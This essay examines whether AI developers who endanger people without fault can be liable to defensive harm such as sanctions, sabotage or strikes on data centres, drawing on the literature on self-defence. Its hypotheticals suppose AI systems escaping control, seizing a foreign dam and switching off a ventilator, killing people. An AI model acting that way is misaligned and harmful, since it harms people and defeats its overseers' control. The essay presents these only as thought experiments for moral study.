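# Whether AI developers who pose a danger without being at fault can be liable to defensive harm

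## What it means to be liable to defensive harm

An AI program (the company, state body or mixture of the two that builds a frontier AI system, with its staff and equipment) can endanger people in other countries without attacking anyone. Suppose a program in one country is training a system far more capable than any before it. Its staff mean no harm. They hope to cure diseases, get rich or stay ahead of a rival, and they take the precautions that seem sensible to them. But the system may escape their control and cause a disaster, and most of the people who would die live abroad and had no say in the matter. A second country believes it is in danger. Talks have failed, and its government is considering force, such as a cyberattack or missile strike on the data centre. Would the second country wrong the people it harmed?

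*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such a situation could arise. A race between the United States and China to build AI far more intelligent than humans would carry two familiar risks of arms races, that a rival gets ahead or that war breaks out, and a new one, that humanity loses control of the AI. Loss of control could happen without anyone acting maliciously, because competitors in a hurry have reason to cut corners on safety.

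In the philosophy of self-defence and war, a person is liable to defensive harm when a harm needed to avert a threat would not wrong them. Philosophers developed this theory using cases about drivers, householders and soldiers. Applying it to AI developers means inferring from those cases, some of which fit better than others.

### Losing a right against harm

Being liable to harm is different from deserving it. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) argues that if a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. There is no such reason if he is merely liable, because liability concerns only how to deal with a threat. Similarly, punishment responds to something a person did, whereas defensive harm is meant to prevent something. If the AI program in the example shuts itself down for good, a government that bombs it afterwards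 is not acting in defence, however reckless the program had been.

"Liability" also has a legal sense, which is the usual one in AI policy. Ramakrishnan (2026), for example, uses it to mean what developers legally owe once harm has occurred, and argues that such liability is an inadequate way to govern frontier AI. McMahan compares the two senses, saying that tort law settles who bears a harm after it has happened, while liability to defensive harm settles beforehand who should bear a harm that somebody must bear.

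People ordinarily have rights against others' killing them, injuring them or wrecking their property. A liable person lacks such a right against a particular harm, inflicted for a particular purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes how philosophers disagree about why the person lacks it. On the most common view, people forfeit the right by what they do. Kai Draper thinks instead that nobody ever had a right against harm in those circumstances, so there is nothing to forfeit. Victor Tadros uses a wider notion of liability, on which people are liable to whatever burdens they have a duty to bear, as a taxpayer is liable for tax without having done anything wrong. The choice between these views makes little difference for a murderer, but it could make a large one for a blameless developer, who might have a duty to accept some burden for the sake of the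 people in danger despite having done nothing that looks like giving up a right.

Whether the target of defensive harm is liable to it affects what he and others may do during the attack and what he is owed afterwards. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, compares two justified harms. In one, a passer-by kills a villain because nothing else will save the villain's victim. In the other, a man running to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The bystander has a claim to an apology or some compensation, but neither the villain nor his estate has such a claim. The villain also may not fight back against the passer-by, and outsiders may normally intervene only on the victim's side.

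If the people inside a data centre are liable to the harm a raid would cause them, the guards may not shoot at the raiders, an ally may not send air defences, and nobody owes reparations. If they are not liable, the raid might still have a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming people who keep their right against harm because doing so prevents far greater harm. But then the victims have a claim to compensation, and some philosophers would add that they may resist by force. Two governments could therefore agree that the raid should go ahead but disagree about resistance, allied help and compensation.

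### Who counts as a threatener

Nearly every account of liability starts from an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm and has not consented to it. People who pose such threats differ greatly in how far the threat is their own doing.

A culpable threatener is to blame and has no full excuse, like a man who tries to murder a colleague out of jealousy. A minimally responsible threatener freely did something they knew carried a risk, is not to blame for it, and now endangers an innocent person. The standard example is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. A non-responsible threat is someone who has not acted at all, or who could not have foreseen the danger, like a man whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards somebody lying below. (The labels vary from author to author. McMahan counts the driver among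 "innocent threats", while Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, keeps "innocent" for people like the falling man.)

A person can be culpable without being hostile. Bazargan treats responsibility as a scale, with the careful driver near the bottom and the murderer at the top. A person becomes culpable at the point where their conduct shows that they gave too little weight to the risk to others. Negligence, which is failing to notice or guard against a risk when a reasonable agent would have done so, is past that point. So is recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk with others' safety. An AI developer who attacks nobody could therefore fall almost anywhere on the scale.

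Philosophers mainly disagree about how far up the scale someone must be to be liable. On the causal account, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, a person is liable if they will violate someone's right not to be harmed unless stopped, even if they have no control over what is happening. On the responsibility account, which McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, the person must be morally responsible for the unjust threat but need not be to blame. On the culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, the person must be to blame. On Jonathan Quong's moral status account, the person must be responsible for the threat and have treated the victim as if they lacked a right that they in fact have.

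The murderer is liable on all four accounts. The careful driver is liable only on the causal and responsibility accounts, and the falling man only on the causal account. So if an AI development program did everything that could reasonably be asked of it but had terrible luck, its liability depends on which account is right. The choice of account matters much less if the program was reckless.

Unlike a car with one driver, an AI program also involves many people. Directors, researchers, chip suppliers and cleaners are connected to the danger more or less closely, and how closely does not settle their liability in any simple way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one person makes arrows, a second poisons them and a third shoots them at a victim. Most readers think all three are fair targets. In another case, 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into a bath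 in which a villain is drowning someone. A hundred litres would be enough, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill one of them to escape. But the arrow-makers and the water-pourers know what they are helping with. Several writers, including McMahan, think most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to lethal force, and a payroll clerk at an AI company looks more like those civilians than like the helpers at the bath.

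### Limits on force

A defender may use only necessary force, even against a murderer. If breaking the attacker's arm would stop him just as well as killing him, killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Necessity is harder to judge when the gentler option is less reliable. Suppose that killing the attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim, and breaking his arm has a 10% chance. Most people would say that killing him is necessary, but many would change their minds if breaking his arm had a 70% chance. A government choosing between sanctions and an airstrike has to make the same comparison without knowing the probabilities.

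(Philosophers also dispute whether unnecessary force wrongs the attacker or is wrong for some other reason. McMahan builds necessity into liability itself, so that nobody is ever liable to pointless harm. Others, such as Helen Frowe, think that a culpable attacker can be liable to a harm that the defender could have avoided inflicting. On the definition used here, a harm has to be needed before anyone is liable to it.)

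Necessary force can still be excessive. Suppose a woman is about to slap a guest for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and the guest can prevent the slap only by killing her with a flamethrower. She is in the wrong and is liable to some harm, but not to being killed. The limit on harm done to a person who is liable to some harm is called narrow proportionality. Rodin argues that narrow proportionality is the same thing as liability, because nobody is liable to harm in general, only to a particular harm that is proportionate in the circumstances.

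Under narrow proportionality, defenders weigh each attacker separately, which matters for large organisations. According to Rodin, if fifty villains attack one victim, each is as liable to lethal force as a lone villain would be. This is hard to accept even when all fifty are murderers, and much harder when they are engineers who are each only slightly responsible for the danger. There is no agreed way to limit the total harm defenders may inflict.

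Wide proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to people who are not liable. If a man defends himself with a grenade that will also injure a passer-by, he has to justify that injury separately, and the good he achieves must considerably exceed it. In a strike on a data centre, the people who are not liable would include families living nearby and patients in a hospital on the same power line. They might also include everyone who would die if the strike began a war, which Rendall and colleagues already count among the dangers of the race.

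Whether someone acted wrongly can be judged by the evidence they had or by the facts. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a pill that every test shows to be safe, and the patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have detected. The doctor acted rightly given what she had reason to believe, but giving the pill was a mistake given the facts. Derek Parfit calls the first standard evidence-relative and the second fact-relative, and the distinction matters to the responsibility account of liability. McMahan holds the careful driver liable because driving that day was wrong in light of the facts, although it was reasonable on the evidence. In *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, Strawser (2023) disagrees, and would hold people liable only if they breach the norms that apply given their own evidence. If Strawser is right, a developer who acts well on the available evidence is never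 liable, even if the system goes on to cause harm.

If liability depends on the facts, the program's staff are liable only if their system would have caused the disaster, and nobody can be sure of that before the system runs. A government could therefore destroy the program on excellent evidence and still wrong everyone it harmed, because the system would have been harmless.

### From sanctions to airstrikes

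Preventive coercion is the use of sanctions, seizure, sabotage or armed force to stop a danger before it is imminent. These measures differ in how much they affect the rights of the people they target, and the mildest hardly affect them. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, signatories would stop selling AI chips to non-signatories. A state that does this withholds something the foreign program may have had no right to, and perhaps no one needs to be liable for that to be permissible. Freezing a company's money or seizing its computers, by contrast, takes what belongs to it. A cyberattack that ruins a training run destroys months of work, and a missile strike kills the people who happen to be working at the site.

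It would be strange if liability to every defensive harm, from losing property to being killed, required the same degree of responsibility. McMahan thinks liability comes in degrees, with more responsible people liable to more severe harm. Bazargan calculates the degree by multiplying the harm a person threatens to cause by their share of full responsibility for it. On this account, the person is liable only to what someone fully to blame for that smaller harm would be liable to. Bazargan puts minimally responsible threateners at between 5% and 10%, purely for illustration. A careful driver who is 5% responsible for a threatened death is therefore liable to the same defensive harm as someone culpably trying to inflict a harm one-twentieth as bad, something like a broken wrist. Nobody may kill a person to prevent a broken wrist, though they may hurt him or take his car. By the same reasoning,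 a careful AI developer could be liable to lose a building full of chips without being liable to be killed.

But the same multiplication can make someone with little responsibility liable when the threatened harm is large. Bazargan imagines a driver who transports volatile materials by motorway for her job. She takes every reasonable precaution, but through bad luck an explosion now threatens 20 people. At 5% responsibility, her share of the harm is one death, so Bazargan concludes that she is liable to lethal force. If an AI disaster threatened a million people, the share of anyone with the same 5% responsibility would be 50,000 deaths. If the formula holds at that scale, being nearly blameless does very little to protect a developer from liability.

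There are reasons to doubt that it holds. It assumes that deaths add up, which Bazargan grants is open to challenge, and he expects Ferzan and Rodin to reject even the result about the 20. How much responsibility a researcher bears also depends on how we divide it among the people in a joint project. Bazargan holds that people who cooperate towards a shared goal can each be responsible for the whole result, but that when many people act separately and no single contribution matters, each may be responsible only for their own part. Quong rejects the sliding scale itself because he thinks the importance of the threatened right, rather than the threatener's degree of blame, determines how much harm the threatener is liable to.

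McMahan argues that the careful driver's lack of fault favours gentler measures, whichever side of that argument is right. If a pedestrian could save her life by accepting a minor injury and doing the driver some non-lethal harm, she might have to do that instead of killing him. A threatened state might likewise have to bear part of the cost of stopping a careful program, for example by buying out its investors before resorting to sabotage.

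Even if the staff of an AI program are liable to everything a government plans to do to them, that alone does not make the attack permissible. McMahan describes a villain who tries to commit murder with a gun that he wrongly believes is loaded. Even if the attempt makes him liable to lethal force, it would be wrong for anyone who knew the gun was empty to kill him, since killing him would achieve nothing. In Rodin's case, killing the villain would save his victim, but the villain is also a surgeon on whom the lives of five other people depend. He is as liable as any other attacker, and the victim's rescuer does not wrong him by killing him, but five innocent people then die because he cannot operate on them. Similarly, if bombing a reckless AI program would set off a nuclear war, the bombing may not wrong the program's directors, but it would still be impermissible because of the harm to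 everyone else.

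## The falling man, the rigged phone and the developer who could not have known

The falling man, whom only the causal account holds liable, comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the usual version, a gust of wind blows a man down a well. A woman at the bottom has no room to move, and his body will crush her, but she will break his fall and he will survive. She has a ray gun that would vaporise him. Most people think she may fire it, even though the man has done nothing at all.

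Unlike the falling man, the threatener in one of McMahan's cases acts freely. A villain has tied a woman to a bomb and secretly altered a stranger's phone so that pressing "send" will set the bomb off. The stranger has entered a number and is about to press "send". The woman cannot warn him, but she has a weapon that would kill him. He cannot know about the bomb, just as the falling man cannot stop falling. A developer whose system turns out to be lethal in a way nobody could have foreseen seems to be in the same position as the stranger.

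### Thomson's argument from rights

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, discusses two truck drivers before turning to the falling man. The first driver hates a woman and is trying to run her down in a meadow. She has an antitank gun and may use it. The second driver bears her no grudge, but attacks her because somebody has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks the woman may still blow up the truck, so the permission does not depend on the driver's malice. Thomson thinks she may also kill the falling man, who is not attacking anyone, so the permission does not depend on an attack either.

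Each of these men will kill the woman unless she kills him. That alone cannot justify her killing him, because the same is true for the malicious driver. Once she raises the antitank gun, she will kill the driver unless he kills her first, yet he plainly may not kill her. Thomson therefore adds that the woman has a right that the falling man not kill her. He will violate that right by landing on her unless she kills him, so Thomson concludes that he has no right that she not kill him.

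This is Thomson's argument for the causal account, and she draws two further conclusions from it. The falling man may not fight back, and a passer-by with a ray gun may kill him on the woman's behalf, because the killing is justified by the coming violation of a right, not by the fact that her own life is at stake. Bystanders keep their rights. If a villain is shooting at the woman and her only escape is over a bridge that will hold one person, she may not run onto it and topple the man already standing there, because he is not going to kill her.

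Thomson discusses only cases in which the threatener will certainly kill, and leaves open what to say when the harm is merely probable. This is a large omission for governments worried about AI.

### Falling stones and blocked exits

The usual objection to Thomson compares the falling man to a falling boulder. A boulder can kill someone, but it cannot violate her rights, because nobody can have a right that a boulder not fall on her. An unconscious man has no more control over his fall than a boulder does. McMahan and Otsuka both argue that he therefore violates no right by landing on someone, and so keeps his own right not to be killed.

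The philosopher Frances Kamm has suggested a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops. Only moral agents can have duties, and the falling man, unlike the boulder, is a moral agent. People can also fail in a duty without doing anything. Someone who forgets a promised lunch with a friend has broken the promise, although forgetting is not an action and was not under their control. But this example supports the reply less than it seems to, since we hold forgetful people to their promises partly because they could have written the appointment down. The falling man had no similar chance to take precautions.

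Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, expects this exchange to end in stalemate and tries to do without it. Anyone may blow up a boulder that is rolling towards them, even though a boulder cannot do wrong, so a threat need not be wrongful for defence against it to be permissible. Lang thinks the woman may fire because of her own innocence, since she has done nothing to lose her protection and nothing gives the man permission to kill her. But the man has done nothing to lose his protection either. Lang answers that he is the one posing the threat, which again raises the question of why that should matter when he has no control over it.

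A different objection, from Helen Frowe, seems to me more damaging to Thomson than the one about stones.

Someone who maliciously blocks a fire exit, so that a woman inside will burn, is surely liable to defensive harm. Someone who faints in the doorway blocks it just as effectively. If only a person's causal role matters, either both are liable or neither is. Yet Thomson holds that we may not kill people who are innocently in the way, like the man on the bridge.

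### Why a falling man might be no different from a bystander

Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, used the comparison with bystanders to argue against killing the falling man. Smith (2023), in *Refuting Otsukas MET*, quotes Otsuka's definition of a bystander as someone who neither endangers the victim's life nor is responsible for whatever does. The falling man does endanger the victim's life, but he is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is. Otsuka thinks responsibility is what counts, so the two have the same moral standing. Since the victim may not kill a bystander to save herself, she may not kill the falling man either.

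Someone who is sure that the woman may kill the falling man could reverse the argument and conclude that she may also kill bystanders. Otsuka considered this reversal in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003). If the two killings are morally equivalent, we have to give up one of two firm intuitions, but the equivalence alone does not determine which.

Frowe denies that killing the falling man is equivalent to killing a bystander, because killing a bystander means using that person, whereas killing the falling man only removes a danger. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, replies with a case in which a murderer stands behind an innocent woman. The intended victim has a weak gun and has to shoot the woman out of the way before he can hit the murderer. He would be better off if she were not there, so he does not use her. Killing her still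 seems wrong, which suggests that killing an innocent person to remove them can be as impermissible as killing to use them.

McMahan's other main case is about timing. An unconscious woman falls down a well, lands on a man at the bottom and fatally damages one of his organs. A surgeon arrives who could save him by taking the same organ from her, which would kill her. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not do this, but many of the same people would have let the surgeon shoot her a moment earlier, while she was falling. McMahan doubts that a moment can make such a difference. Frowe can answer that taking the organ uses the woman, while shooting her does not. In reply, McMahan claims that if a would-be murderer has just run a man over, a surgeon may take an organ from the would-be murderer to save the victim. Many readers will find this claim harder to accept than the conclusion it supports.

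Frowe also gives a positive reason why the falling man may be killed. If he could steer himself aside, he would have a duty to do so, even if it caused him some harm. She infers that others may inflict that much harm on him when he cannot steer, and that the rest of the harm of killing him can be justified as the lesser evil. McMahan objects that nobody can have a duty not to be hurled at someone, because nobody can comply with it. But if the man can steer and refuses, he is responsible for the danger from then on and becomes liable to more harm than steering would have caused him.

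McMahan concludes that killing a non-responsible threat to save one person is normally wrong. He applies this even to a soldier about to be shot by a drugged and indoctrinated child. He suspects that people who disagree confuse what is permissible with what is excusable, or apply to the falling man a judgement they formed about murderers.

### Giving extra weight to one's own life

Quong agrees that the falling man is not liable, but thinks the woman may kill him anyway. He explains in Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012) that morality lets each of us give our own life somewhat more weight than it has from an impartial view. Philosophers call this an agent-relative permission because it belongs to the person in danger, not to everyone.

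Without a limit, such a permission would let a starving woman eat a baby. Quong argues that a woman defending herself may not use other people. If the falling man vanished, she would be safe, so killing him only gives her what she would have had without him. If she grabbed a bystander as a shield, she would be benefiting from his presence. The man on the bridge is a problem for this test, because she would also be better off if he vanished. Quong replies that the man has a claim to the space he occupies, and she would be using that space.

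The falling man has the same permission. His life matters especially to him, and he keeps his right against harm, so he may fire back if he has a ray gun of his own. Quong calls the situation a tragic conflict between two innocent people. An outsider's life is not in danger, and liability gives the outsider no reason to favor either person.

This makes the permission a poor basis for action by governments. The officer who launches a missile at a foreign laboratory is usually not defending himself. Some philosophers extend the permission to defending people with whom the defender has a special relationship, and the officer could appeal to his special duties to his fellow citizens. But the laboratory's government has the same relationship with the researchers, and could shoot the missile down for the same reason. An ally with no citizens in danger would not have this reason to join in.

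Thomson rejects the whole approach. If "I'm the one at risk" were a good reason to kill, she argues, it would be hard to say why it wouldn't also permit eating the baby. And if the permission covers people the defender loves, then a bore whom nobody loves has fewer potential defenders than a charming man. Between states, people whose own government is too weak to protect them would be in the bore's position.

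### A model that everyone thought harmless

None of these philosophers applies the argument to AI developers, so we can only infer their verdicts on such a case. Suppose six university researchers train a small model to forecast river levels. Similar models have run for years without trouble, outside reviewers find nothing wrong, and no expert has given any reason to worry. But once the researchers switch it on, an unprecedented fault will lead it to take over the controls of a dam abroad and drown a town of 3,000 people. The town's government discovers this minutes before they switch it on. The government cannot reach the researchers, and only a missile that kills all six will stop them in time.

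On the causal account, the six researchers are as liable as the caller with the rigged phone. Their government could not rightly intercept the missile, and nobody would owe their families anything. That is very hard to accept, because the researchers took every sensible precaution.

They are not liable on the other three accounts, because they could not have known of the danger, are not to blame for it, and did not treat anyone in the town as lacking rights. The strike might still be permissible as the lesser evil, because it would save 500 people for each person it killed. The families of those killed would then have a claim to compensation. If the flood threatened only one person, the accounts would diverge more sharply. Thomson would let anybody kill one researcher to save her, Quong would let her do it herself, and McMahan would normally forbid it.

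The case changes if the model is already running. The researchers are no longer about to do anything, and the missile needs to destroy only the computers beside them. Thomson thinks a woman may not blow up a runaway trolley to save herself if the explosion would also kill a bystander next to the track. The researchers are not clearly bystanders, because they started the model, but a cleaner in the building is one. Most dangers from AI would probably be like this, coming from a system that its makers have already built. So even on the causal account, many of the people inside a data centre would keep their right against harm.

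Destroying empty computers is much easier to justify. McMahan thinks a non-responsible threatener has to accept as much loss as an uninvolved person would have to accept to save the same victim. An uninvolved person would surely have to give up some computers to save a town, so the researchers would too, though the town might owe them replacements. They would also have to switch the model off if a warning reached them in time. If they refused, they would be like the falling man who could steer aside and does not.

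Vallentyne (2022), in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, defends a principle more permissive towards the defender. It allows force against someone who could not have known that a light switch was wired to a bomb, although the limits on force are stricter the less responsible the person is. It also allows lethal defence against an unlikely attack in the distant future if the attack would do enough harm. A government afraid of foreign AI might welcome these permissions, but Vallentyne also accepts a nearly absolute prohibition on harming innocent bystanders, and so doubts that targeted killing by states is permissible in practice. The prohibition would also be an obstacle to an attack that would harm the cleaner.

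### How unlikely a danger must be

On McMahan's account, the researchers are not liable because people are responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. He once thought that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is at least slightly responsible for it, but he changed his mind because of the rigged phone case. However, hardly any danger is completely unforeseeable. A caller could consider that somebody might have turned the phone into a detonator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the caller therefore seems to differ only in degree from a careful driver, whose chance of killing someone is also tiny. Yet McMahan holds that the driver is liable to lethal force and the caller is not liable at all.

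McMahan does not specify how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable. Instead, he holds that people meet the foreseeability condition if their activity is of a type known to carry even a small risk of serious harm to others, or if they ought to have seen a non-negligible risk in the particular circumstances.

The first test is hard to apply because the same activity belongs to many types. The researchers' work could be described as training a model to forecast rivers, which sounds harmless, or as training an AI system, which sounds risky. Quong's account has a similar problem. He thinks liability depends on whether someone was taking part in a justified practice, and he admits that it is often hard to say which description of their conduct is right.

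The second test is more useful because it depends on what the developers could have found out. McMahan says that people who could have avoided becoming a threat by taking reasonable precautions are to some extent responsible for it. A team that skipped the usual safety tests could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the tests would have shown, and anyone who kept building a kind of system after public warnings about it would have less excuse.

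Whether a risk is negligible should also depend on how bad the harm would be. Suppose one phone call in a billion sets off a bomb that kills one person, and one training run in a billion kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is one billionth per call and eight per training run. It would be strange to dismiss the second risk merely because it is no more probable than the first.

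But a bare possibility of disaster cannot be enough for liability, since even a phone call might conceivably start a nuclear war. To be liable, developers must have had a particular reason to think that a system like theirs could be dangerous. The river researchers had no such reason. A second team that trained the same kind of model after the flood would have one, so if its model threatened another town, the team could not claim to be as ignorant as the caller.

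## The conscientious driver and the careful developer

Unlike the river researchers, most companies that train advanced AI know that their systems might do serious harm, so they take precautions and then go ahead. The standard example of someone like this is McMahan's conscientious driver, who keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously. One day freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she blows it up with an explosive she happens to be carrying, and the blast would kill him. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to lethal force even though he meant no harm and was neither reckless nor negligent.

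### Why the driver might have to bear the cost

On McMahan's responsibility account, a person must meet four conditions to be liable. First, he must be a morally responsible agent, which a sleepwalker is not. Second, he must have voluntarily done something of a kind that carries a foreseeable risk. The driver did, because everybody knows that even careful driving sometimes kills people, but the caller with the rigged phone did not, and so is not liable. Third, his act must lack objective justification, meaning that it was unjustified given all the facts, including those he could not have known. The driver's act meets this condition because driving to the shops is not worth a pedestrian's life. Fourth, the threat must be unjust. The threat to the pedestrian is unjust because she has neither consented to it nor made herself liable.

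McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that this might endanger other people, while the pedestrian did nothing that put him at comparable risk. The fact that he could have stayed at home does not distinguish him from her, since she could have done the same. McMahan admits that the difference between them is slight. If they could share the harm, perhaps they should. But they cannot share a death, so one of them has to bear all of it, and he thinks it fairer that this be the driver, who chose to take the risk. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) adds that another important difference between the two people might outweigh such slight responsibility.

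McMahan says that most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about the case, and so need a theory to decide what to think about it. He therefore doesn't treat the case as evidence for his theory, and his conclusion about it depends heavily on the fairness argument.

### The ambulance driver

Suppose the vehicle is an ambulance on its way to an accident. Many people who would let the pedestrian blow up the man's car would hesitate over the ambulance. AI developers who hope to cure diseases might say they are more like the ambulance driver.

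McMahan thinks the good purpose makes no difference to liability. Reaching the accident is not important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian, so given the facts the ambulance driver is no more justified than the man going to the shops. And if her purpose did protect her, we would have to decide about a parent taking a child to the doctor, a man taking his sick dog to the vet, and a philosopher driving to give a talk on liability to defensive killing. McMahan sees no principled place to draw the line. He also notes that people who have to defend themselves rarely know why the driver is on the road. (Governments usually have longer to find out what an AI company is doing and why, so this last point counts for less against a developer.)

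Bazargan is more lenient towards the ambulance driver. We are all better off in a society with ambulances, so we accept, if only hypothetically, the risk of careful ambulance driving. Ordinary drivers don't get the same protection, because public transport could do most of what cars do with less danger. A developer who appealed to this argument would have to show that no safer approach, such as going more slowly or training systems for medicine alone, would produce the same cures. Also, nobody in the threatened country appointed the AI company, whereas Frowe suggests that the community may have appointed paramedics to carry out duties of rescue that everybody shares.

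A developer could also make the stronger claim that training the system was right even given the deaths it would cause. McMahan thinks that an objectively justified act never makes anyone liable. His example is a pilot in a just war who bombs a military site, knowing that the blast will kill civilians across the border in a neutral country. If destroying the site matters enough to justify their deaths, the pilot is not liable, though McMahan thinks the civilians may still shoot him down. But the developer would be in the pilot's position only if the system's actual benefits were large enough to justify the deaths it actually caused. It isn't enough that the deaths were unlikely or that the developer meant well.

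### Paying for harm and being attacked to prevent it

McMahan compares his account with strict liability in tort law, under which people must pay for the damage they cause even if they took every care. The comparison is loose, because the law holds drivers liable only for negligence. If the driver merely injured the pedestrian, he would not have to pay her damages. So on McMahan's view, the pedestrian may kill the driver to prevent an injury for which she could not sue him, at least if the injury would be fatal. Ferzan, who thinks that only people at fault are liable, named an essay after this oddity, *Can't Sue; Can Kill*. McMahan responds that the law would be more just if it made careful drivers pay, although lawmakers also have to consider the effects of such a rule.

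Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, suggests that because driving is useful to almost everyone, including pedestrians, the law does not make careful drivers bear its costs. By contrast, people who carry volatile materials or keep venomous snakes have to pay if someone gets hurt, whatever precautions they took.

Training advanced AI may be an ultrahazardous activity, meaning one in which a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts or legislatures should class it as one, alongside blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, because he thinks AI safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not of stolen data or lost money. The risk of a disaster that kills people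 would meet that test.

Even so, having to pay for damage is different from being liable to attack. Bazargan gives the example of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker owes the owner for the window and the supplies, although he did nothing wrong, but the owner could not rightly have kept him out by force. Bazargan says the driver's case differs because the break-in was justified, given all the facts, whereas running over the pedestrian is not. So the walker's case shows that a blameless person can be liable to pay compensation, but we need a further argument to show that the driver is liable to be killed.

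### Objections to the fairness argument

Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, notes that we would ordinarily treat only a culpable person so harshly. The right to life is among the strongest we have, and Lazar doubts that responsibility as slight as the driver's can cancel it. He describes a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man with a grudge against his former boss. She cannot know what the buyer intends, but she chose to sell guns, which is risky. McMahan's theory apparently implies that the boss may use her as a shield if he has no other way to save himself. A company that legally sold chips to a dangerous AI program would be in much the same position as the gunsmith.

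Lazar also argues that if so little responsibility is enough for liability, then most adults in a country fighting an unjust war are legitimate targets. McMahan replies that a single vote or tax payment makes almost no difference to a war, and that killing the taxpayer would do nothing to stop it. The same reasoning would exempt people who pay for an AI subscription, but not the gunsmith, because the harm would not have happened without the sale.

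Another possible objection is that the pedestrian took a chance too, by walking near a road. Bazargan answers with a case in which only the driver gambles. She drives through a poor village where cars hardly ever appear. Her chance of hitting somebody is small, but much larger than the chance that any one villager out for a walk will be hit, because there are many villagers and only one car.

People threatened by a foreign AI program closely resemble the villagers, but Bazargan's calculation doesn't apply to them. If an AI disaster would kill everybody, each person's chance of dying in it is as high as the developer's chance of killing anyone. A better reason to say these people took no gamble is that they had no way to avoid the risk, whereas a villager worried about cars can stay indoors.

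Burri (2020) gives the most thorough criticism of the fairness argument in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*. The argument relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not through their own choices. On this view, someone hit by a meteorite has a complaint that someone who loses money on shares does not. The driver supposedly resembles the investor, but Burri argues that this is true only in special circumstances.

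Suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes driving because it is dangerous, but without it she could hardly leave the house. The pedestrian is healthy and loves to walk. It does not seem fair that she should die because of a risk that she would gladly have avoided and he never needed to take. Or suppose everyone in town drives about equally often, including the pedestrian. Then the two have made the same choices, and it is only by luck that her brakes failed and not his.

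Burri points out that a society could make careful drivers absorb all the harm that driving causes, or it could let the harm fall on whoever is in the way. Either rule would hold people responsible for their choices if everyone knew it in advance and had equally good options under it, so we would need some other reason to prefer one. Burri therefore thinks responsibility supports the driver's liability only if people have equal opportunities, the gamble was reasonably avoidable, everyone knows that risk-takers must absorb the harm, there is some independent reason for that rule, and the risks are not mutual. These conditions don't generally hold in the real world. She suspects that culpability is a better basis for liability, because it does not depend on how just a society is.

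McMahan takes the opposite view of mutual risks. He imagines that the runaway car threatens another careful driver, and says most people would still think that the threatened driver may defend herself and that the driver of the runaway car may not fight back. He may be right about what most people would think, but this is only the intuition that Burri challenges, and it doesn't explain why luck should determine who loses the right to life.

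Quong denies that the pedestrian had a right that careful drivers stay off the road. Careful driving benefits almost everyone, even people without cars, who ride buses and receive deliveries. Its risks do not fall mainly on one group, and any harm it causes is accidental. A careful driver therefore treats nobody as if they lacked a right, so on Quong's account he is not liable. The pedestrian may still kill him, but only because she is morally permitted to favour her own life, and he may defend himself against her for the same reason.

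Frowe answers that Quong counts the risks of one journey but the benefits of all of them. A driver on an icy road cannot excuse himself by saying that driving is usually safe, so it is strange to let him justify a trip to the cinema by pointing to the benefits of buses and deliveries. She gives the example of a surgeon who has to switch on a light to save a patient, with a 1% chance that doing so will burn someone. The surgeon may take that risk, but someone turning on his hall light may not take it merely because surgeons need lights.

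Frowe also distinguishes the right not to be exposed to a risk from the right not to be harmed. She thinks people may drive for pleasure, provided they are willing to bear the losses if something goes wrong. If a man's brakes fail and he knocks down his neighbour's fence, he owes her a new one, however useful driving is in general. If his car is about to kill her, he may not shoot her to stop her from defending herself, because that would make her bear the loss from his driving.

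This seems right about costs like fences. It is less obvious that agreeing to bear the cost of an outing includes agreeing to die for it, and a theory of partial liability is useful here.

### Losing a data centre, a hand or a life

Bazargan thinks that the driver is liable to part of the harm and that the rest needs a lesser-evil justification. His invented figures show how the view works. Suppose a careful developer owns a small data centre and runs it alone. Her system has escaped her control and is about to switch off a ventilator abroad, killing a 20-year-old patient who would otherwise live another 60 years. The developer is 5% responsible, and she also has 60 years left.

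As before, Bazargan treats the developer as though she were fully to blame for a harm one-twentieth as bad as death. He then supposes that someone fully to blame is liable to ten times the harm she threatens. On that assumption, the developer is liable to a harm half as bad as death, or roughly the loss of 30 years of life.

If wrecking the data centre would save the patient, the developer is liable to lose it, and nobody owes her a new one. If saving the patient would require a raid in which the developer would lose a hand, she is probably liable to that too, because most people would rather lose a hand than 30 years of life. But if it would require a missile strike, she would lose 60 years of life, which is 30 more than she is liable to lose.

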